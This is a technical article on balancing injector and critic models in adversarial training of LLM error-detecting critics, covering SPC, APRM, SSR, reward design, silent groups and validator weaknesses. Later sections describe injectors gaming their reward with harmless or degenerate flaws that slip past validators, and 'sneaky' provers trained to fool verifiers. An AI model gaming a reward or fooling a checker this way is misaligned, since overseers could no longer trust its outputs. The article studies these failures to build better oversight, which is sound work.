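# Balancing Injector and Critic Strength During Adversarial Training

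## How the game between injector and critic is set up

In adversarial training of a critic, two language models improve by competing with each other. The *critic* judges whether a piece of work, such as a step in a mathematical solution or a code change, contains an error. In some systems it also explains the error. The *injector* alters correct work to introduce an error, and earns a reward when the error is real and the critic misses it. The critic earns a reward for judging correctly.

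McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) argue in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* that even experienced people will eventually be unable to assess the output of language models reliably, and that a critic, a model that points out errors, could help them. The adversarial method is one way to train a critic. It works only while the injector and critic can both still learn from their contests. If either wins nearly all of them, training stalls or goes astray, so much of the practical work is keeping the two at comparable strength.

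### Why insert errors, and why train a model to do it

Training a critic requires examples whose correct verdict is already known. These are hard to get from natural errors. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) point out in *SPC* that finding the faulty step in a strong model's reasoning takes expert annotators, and that the annotations go out of date as newer models make different mistakes. Many answers also contain no serious error. Inserting an error into a correct answer avoids the search, because whoever inserts it knows where it is and what correct text it replaced.

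McAleese and colleagues built CriticGPT, OpenAI's critic of model-written code, largely on this principle. They paid contractors to insert subtle bugs into code and describe each bug as if they had caught it in review. Raters then used these descriptions as a reference when comparing critiques. They agreed less often when comparing critiques of unmodified code, and training on those comparisons produced worse critics.

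None of this requires a trained injector, because contractors or a simple program can produce a set of errors once for developers to reuse. But the set stays the same while the critic improves. *ATGen* (2025) trains a model to write tests that expose bugs. It identifies a fixed set of buggy code as the limit on what the model can learn, and adds a loop that supplies harder bugs as the model improves.

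A fixed set of inserted errors can also fail to prepare a model for natural mistakes, even when it includes most of them. In *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models*, Wu, Kapur and colleagues (2025) tried to teach small models to notice and correct slips in their own reasoning. They inserted synthetic errors into worked multiplications and Sudoku puzzles, followed each one with an admission of the mistake and the correct step, and trained the models on the result. For Gemma 3 on multiplication, the synthetic errors included 99% of the mistakes sampled from a model trained on clean solutions. Yet Gemma 3 recognized only 20% of those sampled mistakes, compared with 83% of the synthetic ones. Qwen2.5 on Sudoku had the steepest fall, from 94% to 8%, though the team did not measure the overlap there. The experiment tested self-correction, so it applies to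 a separate critic only by analogy. A trained injector's errors could pose the same problem, since nothing in the game itself makes them resemble natural mistakes.

Pahwa, Ge and colleagues (2026) provide more direct evidence for an injector that learns. In *Peer Pressure*, they trained an injector and a code reviewer together and scored the reviewer by balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on faulty and clean work. Guessing gives 50%. On applications absent from training, the reviewer reached 59.3% after supervised training alone, 60.8% with a frozen injector and 64.8% with an injector that kept adapting. Four of the 5.5 points gained over supervised training therefore depended on the injector continuing to adapt, at least in this one study of code security.

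The setup descends from generative adversarial networks, which Ian Goodfellow and colleagues introduced in 2014. In these, one network produces artificial data and another learns to tell it from real data. Building on a 2021 proposal by Anil and colleagues, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) alternated between training a verifier and training a prover in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*. In its "sneaky" role, the prover earned reward for wrong solutions that the verifier accepted. In a successor, *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (2026), the sneaky model needed more training steps to find convincing false proofs in the second round than in the first, which suggests that the verifier had become harder to fool. For CriticGPT, which shares this lineage, OpenAI asked its contractors to check that an existing critic missed each new bug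 in at least one of three attempts, which is roughly the job that a trained injector now does.

### One round, step by step

Self-Play Critic (SPC), a system by Chen and colleagues, illustrates the usual sequence. The injector and critic start from the same general-purpose model. Before the game begins, both go through supervised fine-tuning, which is training to imitate given examples. The injector trains on about 13,000 conversions of correct steps into incorrect ones, and the critic trains on about 21,800 critiques.

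1. Other language models, the solvers, write step-by-step solutions to mathematical problems. The system picks one step at random from a solution that reached the right answer.
2. The injector receives the problem, the solution so far and the chosen step. It selects one of five types of error, such as a miscalculation or a misread condition, and rewrites the step accordingly.
3. A *validator*, independent of both players, decides whether the change really is an error. SPC's validator lets a solver continue from the original step and from the altered one, and compares how often it still reaches the right answer.
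4. The critic receives the problem, the solution so far and the altered step, without the original for comparison. It writes a short analysis that ends in a verdict, correct or incorrect. Untouched correct steps come mixed in with the altered ones, since otherwise a critic could win every contest by flagging everything.
5. Each player receives a reward according to the outcome.
6. A training algorithm updates the weights, the numbers inside each model that determine its behavior, and the updated players can meet again.

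SPC collects many such contests before it updates either model. Its first round used 6,400 examples for the critic and 6,000 for the injector. The injector's examples were split equally among changes that failed validation, real errors that the critic caught, and real errors that it missed. Other systems update far more often. Either way, developers usually save copies of a model's weights at intervals. These copies, called *checkpoints*, allow an injector to play against earlier critics as well as the current one.

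### Rewards, rates and advantages

The updates in step 6 use *reinforcement learning*. A model makes attempts at a task, a rule gives each attempt a number called the *reward*, and the algorithm changes the weights to make high-reward attempts more likely, so no one has to write out the ideal answer. The choice of rewards largely determines what each player learns. For example, APRM, the system in *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (Juneja, Nathani and Wang, 2025), uses nearly the same game as SPC but penalizes the injector less when it is caught.

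| Outcome | Injector in SPC | Injector in APRM | Critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real error, critic misses it | +1 | +1 | −1 |
| Real error, critic catches it | −1 | 0 | +1 |
| Change is not a real error | −1 | −1 | SPC: no contest. APRM: +1 for accepting the step, −1 for flagging it |
| Untouched correct work, critic accepts it | none | none | +1 |
| Untouched correct work, critic flags it | none | none | −1 |

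APRM's zero reward for a caught error matters most when the critic is much stronger than the injector. Even if the critic catches every error, the injector still earns more for a real error than for a failed attempt at one, so its training continues to favor real errors. Under SPC's rewards, both outcomes score −1. The zero also means that the players' rewards do not cancel out, so Juneja and colleagues call the game general-sum rather than zero-sum.

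The *injector win rate* is the share of valid inserted errors that the critic misses, and the *detection rate* is the share it catches. Changes that fail validation count toward neither. When Chen and colleagues matched their initial injector against their initial critic, the injector win rate was 20.6%, so the detection rate was 79.4%.

A third number, the *false alarm rate*, is the share of correct work that the critic flags, and it can be completely invisible in the game's score. Before any training of this kind, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct flagged 85.2% of the erroneous steps in a test set that Chen and colleagues drew from human-annotated solutions, but it also flagged 81.4% of the correct steps.

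A raw reward does not tell the algorithm much. A +1 on an easy example may deserve little credit, while a +1 on a hard one deserves a lot. Many current methods solve this with a *group*, a set of G attempts at the same task. If attempt i earns reward Rᵢ and the average reward in the group is R̄, then the *group-relative advantage* of the attempt is

Aᵢ = Rᵢ − R̄

Training makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. Suppose a critic writes eight critiques of the same altered step, and six catch the error (+1) while two miss it (−1). The average reward is 0.5. Subtracting it from each reward gives every successful critique an advantage of 0.5 and every failed one −1.5, so each of the rare failures weighs more than each of the common successes. If all eight catch the error, the average is +1 and every advantage is zero. In such a *silent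 group*, comparing the critiques gives no learning signal, however good they were.

Pahwa and colleagues describe two common variants, GRPO and RLOO, both of which draw the whole group from a single model. RLOO leaves the attempt being scored out of the average, which rescales all the advantages by the same factor without changing their signs. GRPO usually divides the advantages by the spread of rewards in the group.

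Comparing attempts at the same task can help even when the algorithm does not require it. Chen and colleagues had the critic judge each altered step four times, then trained it on pairs of right and wrong critiques of the same step. After one round, the critic scored 76.8% on ProcessBench, a benchmark of human-annotated solutions, compared with 75.0% without the pairing.

### The three systems behind much of the evidence

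SPC and APRM both train critics in the full sense. SPC's critic writes a critique before giving its verdict, while APRM's is a *process reward model*, which scores a solution step by step instead of only its final answer, and outputs only a verdict of correct or incorrect. This difference is smaller in training than it looks, because SPC's reward depends only on the verdict, so a critique that reaches the right verdict for a wrong reason still earns the full +1.

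The third system, Self-play SWE-RL (SSR), comes from software engineering. Wei, Sun and colleagues (2026) present it in *Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL*, which first appeared in 2025 before the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) published it the following year. One model works inside real code repositories and alternates between inserting bugs and repairing them.

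| | SPC | APRM | SSR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Judge steps in mathematical solutions | Judge steps in mathematical solutions | Repair bugs in software repositories |
| Base model | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Llama-3.1-8B | CWM-sft, a code model with 32 billion parameters |
| Players | Injector ("sneaky generator") and critic | Injector ("generator") and process reward model | Bug injector and bug solver |
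| Shared weights | No, two separately tuned copies | No, two separate models | Yes, one model with two prompts |
| Validator | Effect of the change on a solver's success | Rules that compare the altered step with a reference step | Execution of tests |
| Injector's reward | +1 if the critic misses a real error, otherwise −1 | +1 if missed, 0 if caught, −1 if not a real error | −1 for an invalid bug; highest for valid bugs that the solver repairs seldom but not never |
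| Second player's reward | +1 for a right verdict, −1 for a wrong one | +1 for a right verdict, −1 for a wrong one | +1 if all tests pass after the repair, otherwise −1 |
| Baseline for comparing rewards | Average over all samples | Not group-relative; uses PPO, an older algorithm that limits the size of each update | Groups of typically eight attempts |

SSR has a solver instead of a critic, so its results apply to critics only by analogy. The injector hides each bug by weakening the tests that would expose it, and the solver receives the reverse of that weakening as a specification of what the repaired program must do. The solver therefore never has to decide whether anything is wrong, because it starts with a fairly exact description of the missing behavior. It also never receives a bug-free program, so SSR has no equivalent of a false alarm. The basic structure does carry over, in which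 one player sets problems, the other player's success rate measures their difficulty, and a validator sits between them.

Wei and colleagues found that the full game worked better than training on repair alone with bugs from earlier runs. This resembles the finding that an adapting injector beats a frozen one. But their injector and critic share weights, so practice at inserting bugs also changes the model that repairs them. Wei and colleagues suggest that inserting bugs teaches skills of its own, such as finding the relevant tests and breaking functionality in meaningful ways. Part of the advantage may therefore come from this practice rather than from fresh opposition, and a separate critic could not rely on getting that part. *Learning Robust Reasoning through Guided Adversarial Self-Play* (2026) also uses shared weights, prompting one model both to corrupt a stretch of reasoning and to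 recover from the corruption.

### What balance is for

The purpose of balancing the injector and critic is to train a critic that finds natural errors, the ones that models and people make without being asked to. The critic needs to lose sometimes and the injector needs to win sometimes, because otherwise the rewards hardly vary and both learn little. Imbalance can also make the critic worse, as a lopsided pairing did in SPC's second round.

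An even score can still come from a useless critic, since one that decided by coin toss would miss about half of all valid errors and give the injector a 50% win rate. A rising score doesn't prove progress either. Pahwa and colleagues note that the critic's training reward keeps climbing when the injector stops improving, so they judged the critic against an outside attacker and older opponents instead. Chen and colleagues likewise report their main results on natural errors. On ProcessBench, which contains solutions from twelve models, their critic's score rose from 70.8% before the game to 77.7% after two rounds.

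Inserted errors differ from natural ones in ways that adjusting the relative strength of injector and critic won't remove. McAleese and colleagues found that the bugs their contractors inserted were more severe on average than the natural bugs in their comparison set, and harder for people to spot. An injector may also fail to produce some kinds of error. APRM's critic repeatedly accepted solutions that applied a theorem without checking its conditions, such as using a convergence test for alternating series on a series whose signs did not alternate with every term. Juneja and colleagues suspect that their injector had difficulty producing errors of that kind, in which case the critic had little chance to learn to catch them, whatever the win rate.

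## Why learning stalls when one side wins almost every time

When the critic catches nearly every inserted error, neither it nor the injector has much left to learn from the game. The main cause is silent groups, which become more common as the contest grows more lopsided, at a rate we can find with a short calculation.

### How often a group carries a signal

Suppose a critic writes G independent critiques of the same altered step and has probability p of catching the error each time. All G critiques catch it with probability p^G, and all G miss it with probability (1 − p)^G. Either way the group is silent. The probability of a *mixed* group, with at least one catch and one miss, is therefore

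1 − p^G − (1 − p)^G

Koyluoglu (2026), in *Thompson-Sampled Curriculum for GRPO*, uses the same formula for models that solve problems, with p as the chance of a correct answer. If every error is equally hard for the critic, p is simply the detection rate:

| Detection rate | Injector win rate | Mixed groups, G = 4 | Mixed groups, G = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 87.5% | 99.2% |
| 90% | 10% | 34.4% | 57.0% |
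| 99% | 1% | 3.9% | 7.7% |

The shares are the same when the injector is the stronger side. If it wins 99% of contests, only 7.7% of the critic's groups of eight contain both wins and losses.

Larger groups help less than the table suggests. When misses are rare, nearly every miss falls in a different group, so the number of mixed groups depends on the total number of critiques and hardly at all on group size. At a 99% detection rate, 800 critiques contain about eight misses, which produce about eight mixed groups at either group size. Some training methods, such as DAPO, discard silent groups and generate more until the batch is full. At that detection rate, filling a batch with 32 mixed groups of eight would take about 3,300 critiques instead of 256.

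Silent groups are common. Koyluoglu gave the untrained model Qwen3-1.7B eight attempts at each of 37,970 mathematics problems, and 51.4% of the groups were silent. *SWE-growth* (Liang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports 50 silent groups out of 63, with four attempts in each, in a game of inserting and repairing software bugs.

Koyluoglu also tested whether avoiding these groups improves learning. Choosing problems likely to produce varied rewards removed 55–96% of the silent groups. At each method's best settings, training on these problems raised accuracy by 5.4 points, compared with 4.1 points for randomly chosen problems, and required no extra attempts. The experiment involved solvers, but the same arithmetic applies to a critic that learns from groups. *Train Less, Learn More* (2026) reports a correlation of −0.86 across checkpoints between performance and the share of problems on which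 every attempt failed. This evidence is weaker because a worse model would fail more problems even if silent groups did no harm.

A silent group, one whose advantages are all zero, can still change the model. Many training algorithms include a penalty for drifting away from a reference model, usually the model as it was before training, and this penalty remains when the advantages vanish. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) found that the penalty dominated the updates on 190 mathematics problems that a small model had either always or never solved in 512 attempts. A critic whose groups are mostly silent might therefore move back toward its starting behavior instead of staying the same.

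### Uneven difficulty hides behind an average

The table assumes that all errors are equally hard to catch. Suppose instead that a critic always catches the same 90% of errors and never catches the rest. The injector win rate is still 10%, as in the middle row, but no group provides a learning signal.

The formula for mixed groups is concave in p (its curve bends downward everywhere), so averaging it over errors of varying difficulty gives a lower value than applying it once to the average detection rate. The percentages in the table are therefore upper limits, and a real set of errors will usually fall short of them. Developers who want to know whether a critic still receives a signal need to record the share of mixed groups, because they can't determine it from the win rate alone.

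The two kinds of silent group in this example call for different responses. The injector can move on from an error that the critic always catches. An error that the critic never catches may be just what it needs to learn, but there is no successful critique to reinforce, and more attempts will not produce one. Supervised fine-tuning can supply the missing example. In *Vanishing Gradients in Reinforcement Finetuning of Language Models*, Razin, Zhou and colleagues (2023) found it the most promising remedy for inputs on which a model's rewards hardly vary. On some datasets, reinforcement learning after supervised fine-tuning on only 1% of the inputs reached 96% of the reward that it reached after fine-tuning on all of them. The models they used, GPT-2 and T5, are small and old by current standards, but the remedy suits this game well because the developer has both the original and altered steps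 and can build a correct critique from the difference.

### The injector stalls too

The injector can learn from its own groups of G attempts to alter the same step. Under SPC's rewards, an attempt receives +1 only if the change is a real error and the critic misses it. Because both conditions must hold, the injector's groups tend to stop providing a learning signal before the critic's do.

With one of their solvers, Chen and colleagues found that 21.5% of the initial injector's changes passed validation. The initial critic missed 20.6% of such errors, so only about 4% of the injector's attempts succeeded. SPC does not compare the injector's attempts in groups, but if it did, with eight in each, at most about 30% of the injector's groups would have contained both successes and failures, compared with up to 84% of the critic's.

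If the critic catches every error, both players lose their learning signal, because every critique of an altered step earns +1 and every attempt by the injector earns −1. These rewards don't distinguish a subtle error that nearly worked from a clumsy one, so the injector can't learn to improve. While it stays weak, the critic's groups on altered steps give no signal either. The deadlock may not be permanent, because the critic also judges unaltered work, where rewards within a group can still vary. There it can only learn to flag less often, which might eventually lead it to miss some errors and give the injector some successes to learn from.

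Juneja and colleagues give caught errors a reward of 0, which can delay the injector's stall because a group containing both caught errors and changes that failed to introduce an error still provides a training signal. With 21.5% of changes valid, up to 86% of groups of eight would contain both. But the injector can learn only to produce real errors from such a group, because caught errors earn 0 whether they are blatant or subtle. This signal also disappears once every change is valid.

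SSR makes a similar distinction. Wei and colleagues penalize invalid bugs by −1 but give a smaller penalty, −α, to bugs that the solver always or never repairs, so that the injector can still learn from them.

### An older form of the problem

Generative adversarial networks ran into a version of this stall in 2014. In these, the discriminator assigns each sample x a probability D(x) of being real. In the original formulation by Goodfellow and colleagues, the generator tries to minimize the average, over its own samples, of

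log(1 − D(x))

Early in training, the generator's samples are so poor that the discriminator rejects them with near certainty, and D(x) is close to 0. The generator's loss is then almost flat. Its slope with respect to the discriminator's raw score, before that score is converted into a probability, is −D(x), so at D(x) = 0.01 its magnitude is only 0.01. The generator therefore receives its weakest signal when it is losing most heavily, a condition called *saturation*.

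Goodfellow and colleagues proposed that the generator maximize log D(x) instead, an objective known as the non-saturating loss. It still favors samples that the discriminator scores as real, but the slope becomes 1 − D(x), or 0.99 at the same point.

The fix does not transfer directly to an injector that receives only +1 or −1. A generator's training signal passes through the discriminator, so it carries information about which small change to a sample would raise D(x), even if the discriminator rejects every sample. The injector's rewards carry no such information, and scaling up identical rewards leaves them identical. A closer equivalent would reward the injector according to the probability the critic assigns to the altered step being correct. Two caught errors with probabilities of 1% and 4% would then receive different rewards.

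### Averaging over the whole batch

In principle, a developer can avoid silent groups by comparing each reward with an average over many different tasks. Chen and colleagues do this in SPC, where the *baseline* (the number subtracted from each reward) is the average over all samples. A critique that catches an error then has a positive advantage even if every other critique of that error also caught it.

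If the critic earns +1 for catching an altered step and −1 for missing one, and it catches 99% of them, its average reward on altered steps is 0.98. Each catch then has an advantage of 0.02, and each miss has an advantage of −1.98. The critic still gets a training signal, but in a thousand critiques of altered steps, the ten misses carry as much total weight as the 990 catches.

Razin and colleagues proved that the expected update from an input approaches zero as the spread of the model's rewards on that input shrinks. A different baseline does not change this, because subtracting the same number from every possible reward does not affect the expected update. If a critic always catches a certain error, a batch baseline still reinforces whichever correct critiques the critic happened to write, but these pushes cancel out over many samples.

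If a critic flags every step in a batch where half the steps contain errors, its average reward is 0, so its advantage is +1 on each step with an error and −1 on each correct step. These advantages are nonzero, but all critiques of a given step earn the same reward, so the expected update is zero.

Relying so heavily on a few lost contests probably invites overfitting, though no experiment described here isolates this effect. A critic that trains repeatedly on a stored set of contests, as SPC's does, could memorize the few errors it missed without learning anything that applies to others. The validator may also have been wrong to count some of those misses as errors. If 1% of the supposed errors were harmless, a perfect critic would accept exactly those, and training would penalize it for these correct judgments.

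In SPC, Chen and colleagues choose the critic's training examples so that half earned +1 and half earned −1. The critic's losses therefore make up half of the final set, though they may be hard to collect. After the first round, 25.4% of the injector's changes passed validation with the same solver as before. At that rate, finding one error that the critic missed would take about 30 attempts if the injector won 13.2% of contests, but about 12 if it won 32.5%. A developer with a fixed budget would have fewer distinct missed errors to train on in the more lopsided game.

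Hu, Liu and colleagues (2025), however, argue in *REINFORCE++* that comparison within groups causes overfitting, because it rewards a model for beating its other attempts at the same task rather than for doing well overall. They trained a model on 30 competition problems and tested it on the following year's. With GRPO, which compares and scales rewards within each group, the model solved 95.0% of the training problems and none of the new ones on a single attempt. With comparison and scaling across the whole batch, it solved 71.0% and 2.5%. Given 16 attempts at each new problem, it scored 0.4% with GRPO and 40.0% with the batch-wide method. The experiment had no opponent and did not vary how rare failures were, so it doesn't show what happens when a critic almost always wins. But the results make it hard to blame the batch baseline alone for overfitting in SPC.

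Group methods can also place great weight on a rare loss. If seven of eight critiques catch an error and GRPO divides by the spread of the group's rewards, the single miss gets an advantage of −2.47, compared with −0.94 for each miss in an evenly split group. *TRiMS* (2026) links this amplification to noisy, unstable training and divides by the spread across the batch instead. *Magistral* (2025) also raises concern about the amplification, but its tests on a reasoning model found no significant difference in performance between scaling by group, by batch and not at all.

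### What happened in SPC's second round

SPC provides the most direct test of a lopsided game between an injector and a critic. After the first round, which paired the initial versions of both models, the critic scored 76.8% on ProcessBench. The injector improved too, but not enough to keep up. Chen and colleagues measured how each version of the injector fared against the first two critics:

| Injector | Win rate against the initial critic | Win rate against the round-one critic |
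|---|---|---|
| Initial | 20.6% | 12.1% |
| After round one | 32.5% | 13.2% |
| After round two | 30.3% | 14.8% |

For the second round, Chen and colleagues first paired the newest injector with the newest critic, and the injector won 13.2% of contests. A critic trained on these results mixed with the first round's data scored 72.0%, down from 76.8%. They then paired the same injector with the initial critic, and the injector won 32.5% of contests. Training a critic on those results, again mixed with the first round's data, raised the score to 77.7%.

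Chen and colleagues suggest that the first pairing led to overfitting, and that such an unbalanced game might keep the critic from learning anything new. They compare the game to chess, where players learn most from opponents of similar skill. A second run without balancing supports their concern, as its score fell from 75.0% after one round to 71.6% after two, though that run also didn't pair right and wrong critiques of the same step.

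The win rate was not the only difference between the two main runs, however:

| | Injector against the round-one critic | Injector against the initial critic |
|---|---|---|
| Injector win rate | 13.2% | 32.5% |
| Source of the second-round critiques | Round-one critic | Initial critic |
| Starting checkpoint for training | Not stated | Initial critic |
| ProcessBench score afterward | 72.0% | 77.7% |

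The interpretation of the unbalanced run depends heavily on its starting checkpoint, which Chen and colleagues do not state. In the balanced run, they trained the initial critic on both rounds of data together, and the instructions with their published code describe the same procedure. If the unbalanced run instead continued from the round-one critic, that model trained on the first round's data a second time, which could by itself cause overfitting. If it began from the initial critic, training improved the critic slightly, from 70.8% to 72.0%, and the question is why adding the second round's data removed most of the gain from the first.

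The runs also differed in which version of the critic wrote the training critiques. In the balanced run, the initial critic wrote all the critiques it later trained on. In the unbalanced run, the initial critic wrote the first-round critiques and the round-one critic wrote the second-round ones. A large part of the unbalanced run's data therefore came from a different version of the model than the one being trained, whichever checkpoint training started from. Reinforcement learning often works less well on such data, so this might explain some of the drop even if the win rate had no effect.

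The first round's success also makes it hard to draw a simple rule about balance. The injector won 20.6% of the time in that round, closer to the failed pairing's 13.2% than to the successful pairing's 32.5%, yet the round produced the largest gain of all. If imbalance caused the later drop, its effect must either begin quite sharply somewhere below 20.6% or depend on something else that changed between rounds.

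The 13.2% may not measure skill alone. On PRM800K, a set of human-annotated solutions from the same collection as the problems in the game, the first round raised the critic's detection rate from 74.2% to 86.1%, but also raised its false alarm rate from 32.2% to 40.6%. The injector may have struggled partly because the critic flagged more often, whether or not there was an error. The pattern was reversed on DeltaBench, which contains longer solutions.

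Chen and colleagues give no error bars for the critic's scores. Their version of ProcessBench has 3,400 steps, half of them correct, which implies a sampling error of roughly 0.7 points on a score near 77%. The 4.8-point drop is too large for the choice of test steps to explain, but scores could also vary between training runs, and Chen and colleagues do not report repeated runs.

The final gain is much less certain. From the first round to the second, the balanced run improved by only 0.9 points on ProcessBench, which could be sampling error. Scores also rose from 72.8% to 75.8% on PRM800K and from 58.8% to 60.5% on DeltaBench, so some improvement is plausible. But the final critic had trained on about 13,200 examples from the game, compared with 6,400 for the round-one critic. Without a run that used the same amount of data from the original pairing, it is unclear how much of the gain came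 from a better-matched opponent and how much from more training.

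## Making sure that inserted flaws are real and findable

The injector can earn its reward by inserting subtle, realistic errors, but also by making other changes that are easier to produce. As the critic improves, training pushes the injector toward whatever still wins. That may be a *degenerate flaw*, an inserted change that earns the reward but teaches the critic nothing useful. Some degenerate flaws aren't errors, some are real errors that the critic couldn't find with anything available to it, and others repeat one narrow trick, made easier or harder to suit the critic. These flaws can account for most of the injector's wins even when its win rate looks healthy, so developers need to rule them out before adjusting the balance between the injector and critic.

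### Harmless changes that pass as errors

Suppose the validator accepts 1,000 insertions as errors, but 50 of them are harmless. The critic flags 10% of the harmless ones and correctly accepts the other 45, but the game scores those 45 as misses and rewards the injector for each. If the critic catches 90% of the 950 real errors, it misses 95. The injector therefore wins 140 contests, 45 of them (32%) with harmless insertions.

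The picture changes quickly as the critic gets stronger:

| Real errors caught | Real errors missed | False wins | False share of injector's wins | Apparent injector win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 190 | 45 | 19% | 23.5% |
| 90% | 95 | 45 | 32% | 14.0% |
| 95% | 47.5 | 45 | 49% | 9.3% |
| 99% | 9.5 | 45 | 83% | 5.5% |
| 100% | 0 | 45 | 100% | 4.5% |

The validator is equally accurate in every row. In general, if a share ε of the accepted insertions is harmless, the critic flags a share f of those, and it catches a share d of the real errors, then the false share of the injector's wins is

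ε(1 − f) / [ε(1 − f) + (1 − ε)(1 − d)]

Only the second term in the denominator shrinks as d rises. A validator that was good enough at the start of training can therefore dominate the injector's reward later, even though it hasn't changed.

Harmless changes that pass the validator affect the training of both the injector and the critic. Such a change beats the critic 90% of the time, while a real error beats it 10% of the time, or 1% against the stronger critic. Training will therefore favor harmless changes, so their share is unlikely to stay at 5%. The critic loses a point for each of its 45 correct acceptances and gains one for each of its five false alarms, which teaches it to flag correct work. The untouched correct steps in its training data teach it to accept correct work, but they look much like the harmless changes, so the critic is trained to give opposite answers on similar text.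 SPC fills half of the critic's training set with losses, which would make this worse because the correct acceptances are all scored as losses.

Reading the injector's wins takes much less work than reading a random sample of accepted insertions to discover that a validator is letting harmless ones through. By the same calculation, a reviewer would expect to find two or three harmless insertions in a random sample of 50 accepted ones. In a sample of 50 wins, the reviewer would expect 16 if the critic catches 90% of real errors and 41 if it catches 99%.

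### What each validator lets through

The systems described so far test inserted flaws in quite different ways. Chen and colleagues wanted to avoid the bias of a language model judge, so SPC's validator measures how much an altered step lowers a solver's success rate. The altered step counts as an error if the solver reaches the right answer in at least 75% of attempts from the original step and in none from the altered one.

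The test measures damage, which is not quite the same as error. A correct but confusing step could make the solver fail and so pass as an error. Chance also affects the result. A solver that would recover from a step 30% of the time fails four attempts in a row with probability 24%, and eight in a row with probability 6%. The test also rejects any real error that the solver notices and repairs, so the critic gets little practice on errors from which a solver can recover. The share of changes that passed with one solver rose from 21.5% for the initial injector to 33.6% after two rounds, but this may be partly because the injector learned to make errors more damaging.

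In APRM, Juneja and colleagues first require the altered step to be close to the reference step. It must be between half and twice as long, with a similarity score between 0.5 and 0.9 from a model that compares meaning. Its edit distance (how many characters differ, on a scale from 0 to 1) must be at most 0.35. Further rules check for an actual mistake by testing whether the two steps are algebraically equivalent, whether they give the same numbers, and whether the new step divides by zero, mixes up units or applies a theorem whose conditions don't hold.

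These rules are precise where they apply, but the algebraic and numerical checks return no result when a step can't be turned into an expression or evaluated. They can also mark a correct step as false because it states a different fact from the reference step. Suppose a die shows an even number with probability 4/6. If the reference step calculates that probability and the altered step instead calculates the 2/6 probability of an odd number, the values differ although both are right.

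The errors a validator misses can also affect what the injector learns. Juneja and colleagues suspect that their critic failed to notice unmet theorem conditions because the injector was weak, but the validator may also have overlooked those errors. Such conditions are hard to check with rules, and an injector that loses a point whenever the validator overlooks a real error will stop making that kind of error.

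SSR checks each inserted bug by running tests. Wei and colleagues require a minimum number of tests to pass on the original program and a minimum number of those to fail once the bug is in. To ensure that every altered file contributes to the fault, they also restore each one separately, leaving the rest of the bug in place, and reject the bug unless each restoration makes at least one failing test pass. These checks establish that behavior changed, but defects in the tests can make the results wrong, and a bug that no test covers can't be accepted.

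A fourth design checks the critic's claims instead of an injector's changes. *RLAC* (2025) has no injector. One model writes short biographies or programs, and a critic names one fact as wrong or one test that it predicts the program will fail. An external validator checks the claim. For biographies, it first confirms that the disputed fact appears in the sentence the critic named, so that the critic can't win by inventing an error. It then looks the fact up in Wikipedia. For programs, it runs the critic's test on both the program and a reference solution and compares the results. A language model also wrote the reference solutions, but the team kept only those that did well on existing tests, with an accuracy of 99.7%.

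The weak spots in this table follow from how each test works, not from measured error rates:

| System | Evidence of an error | Could wrongly accept | Could wrongly reject |
|---|---|---|---|
| SPC | A solver that usually succeeds from the original step always fails from the altered one | Correct steps that confuse the solver | Errors that the solver repairs |
| APRM | Rules find a discrepancy with a similar reference step | Correct steps that state something different | Errors that the rules can't compute |
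| SSR | Tests that passed before the change fail after it | Harmless changes, if a test fails at random | Bugs that no test covers |
| *RLAC* | Wikipedia or a reference program contradicts the work | Claims that rest on a mistake in the reference | Errors outside the reference's coverage |

Checking the claims in a critique tests the critic's reasons, which do not affect the rewards in SPC and APRM. The developer of an injector game knows exactly which words changed, so a validator could also require the critique to identify the altered part. That would prevent a critic from being rewarded for flagging a harmless change for an imaginary fault, but it would not help when the critic correctly accepts a harmless change.

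### Why a filter needs a penalty as well

A developer can use the validator's verdict to keep invalid changes out of the critic's training data and to penalize the injector for making them. SPC does both. In one experiment, Chen and colleagues dropped the penalty and trained the injector only on changes that had passed validation. After this training, 12.1% of the injector's changes passed, compared with 25.4% for the injector trained for one round in the normal way. The injector trained without the penalty also had a lower win rate against the initial critic, 19.6% compared with 32.5%.

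The filter would still have passed only validated errors to the critic, but finding one valid error that the critic missed would now take about 42 attempts instead of 12. Without a penalty for failed insertions, nothing trains the injector to keep its changes valid, and here it ended up doing worse than the untrained injector's 21.5%.

The size of the penalty also matters, relative to the injector's reward for a real error that the critic catches. Suppose the validator accepts every real error but also lets through a share q of harmless changes, and the critic again flags 10% of those. Harmless changes then win 0.9q of the time. SPC's rewards give the injector −1 for everything except a win, so it does better with harmless changes whenever they win more often than real errors. If the critic catches 90% of real errors, this happens once q exceeds about 11%. The threshold falls to about 1.1%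 if the critic catches 99%.

Under APRM's rewards, which score a caught error 0 instead of −1, a harmless change earns 1.9q − 1 on average, while a real error earns 0.1 or 0.01. The thresholds for q therefore rise to 58% and 53%. The injector isn't penalized for a real error that the critic catches, so it has much less reason to submit harmless changes in the hope that the validator will mistake them for errors. This seems a strong argument for scoring caught errors above invalid ones, although no one has compared the two schemes directly in a critic game. SSR also separates the two, but only by 0.2, since an invalid bug scores −1 and a valid one that the solver always repairs scores −0.8.

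However, penalties can't replace the filter. *Survive or Collapse* (Pu, Weng et al., 2026) varied the two separately in a related game, where one role writes a short Python program and the other predicts its output. The filter admitted a program only if it ran successfully and gave the same output twice. With the filter on, accuracy rose from about 14% to between 67% and 71%, whichever rewards were used. With it off, accuracy fell below 1% in every run, including one where both roles' rewards were based on the true output. Programs whose output depended on random settings or side effects had filled the training data, so there was often no stable answer to learn.

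The team then let through a fixed share of the programs that failed the check. In these runs, the solver earned reward for agreeing with its own other answers:

| Share of failed programs admitted | Accuracy on the trained task |
|---|---|
| 0% | 67.4% |
| 5% | 66.8% |
| 20% | 65.1% |
| 40% | 0.4% |

Accuracy on new programs showed little sign of the coming collapse, so a developer who tracks only test scores could miss the problem. But the gap between the solver's reward and its true accuracy on the training data had already grown from 0.16 to 0.44 when the filter admitted 5% of failures. In another run, Pu and colleagues kept the filter strict for 150 steps and then admitted 5% of failures. Accuracy was 48.1% at step 500, compared with 68.6% without the change. Oddly, the same leak did little harm when it was present from the start, and a single run may not reliably show the size of the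 effect.

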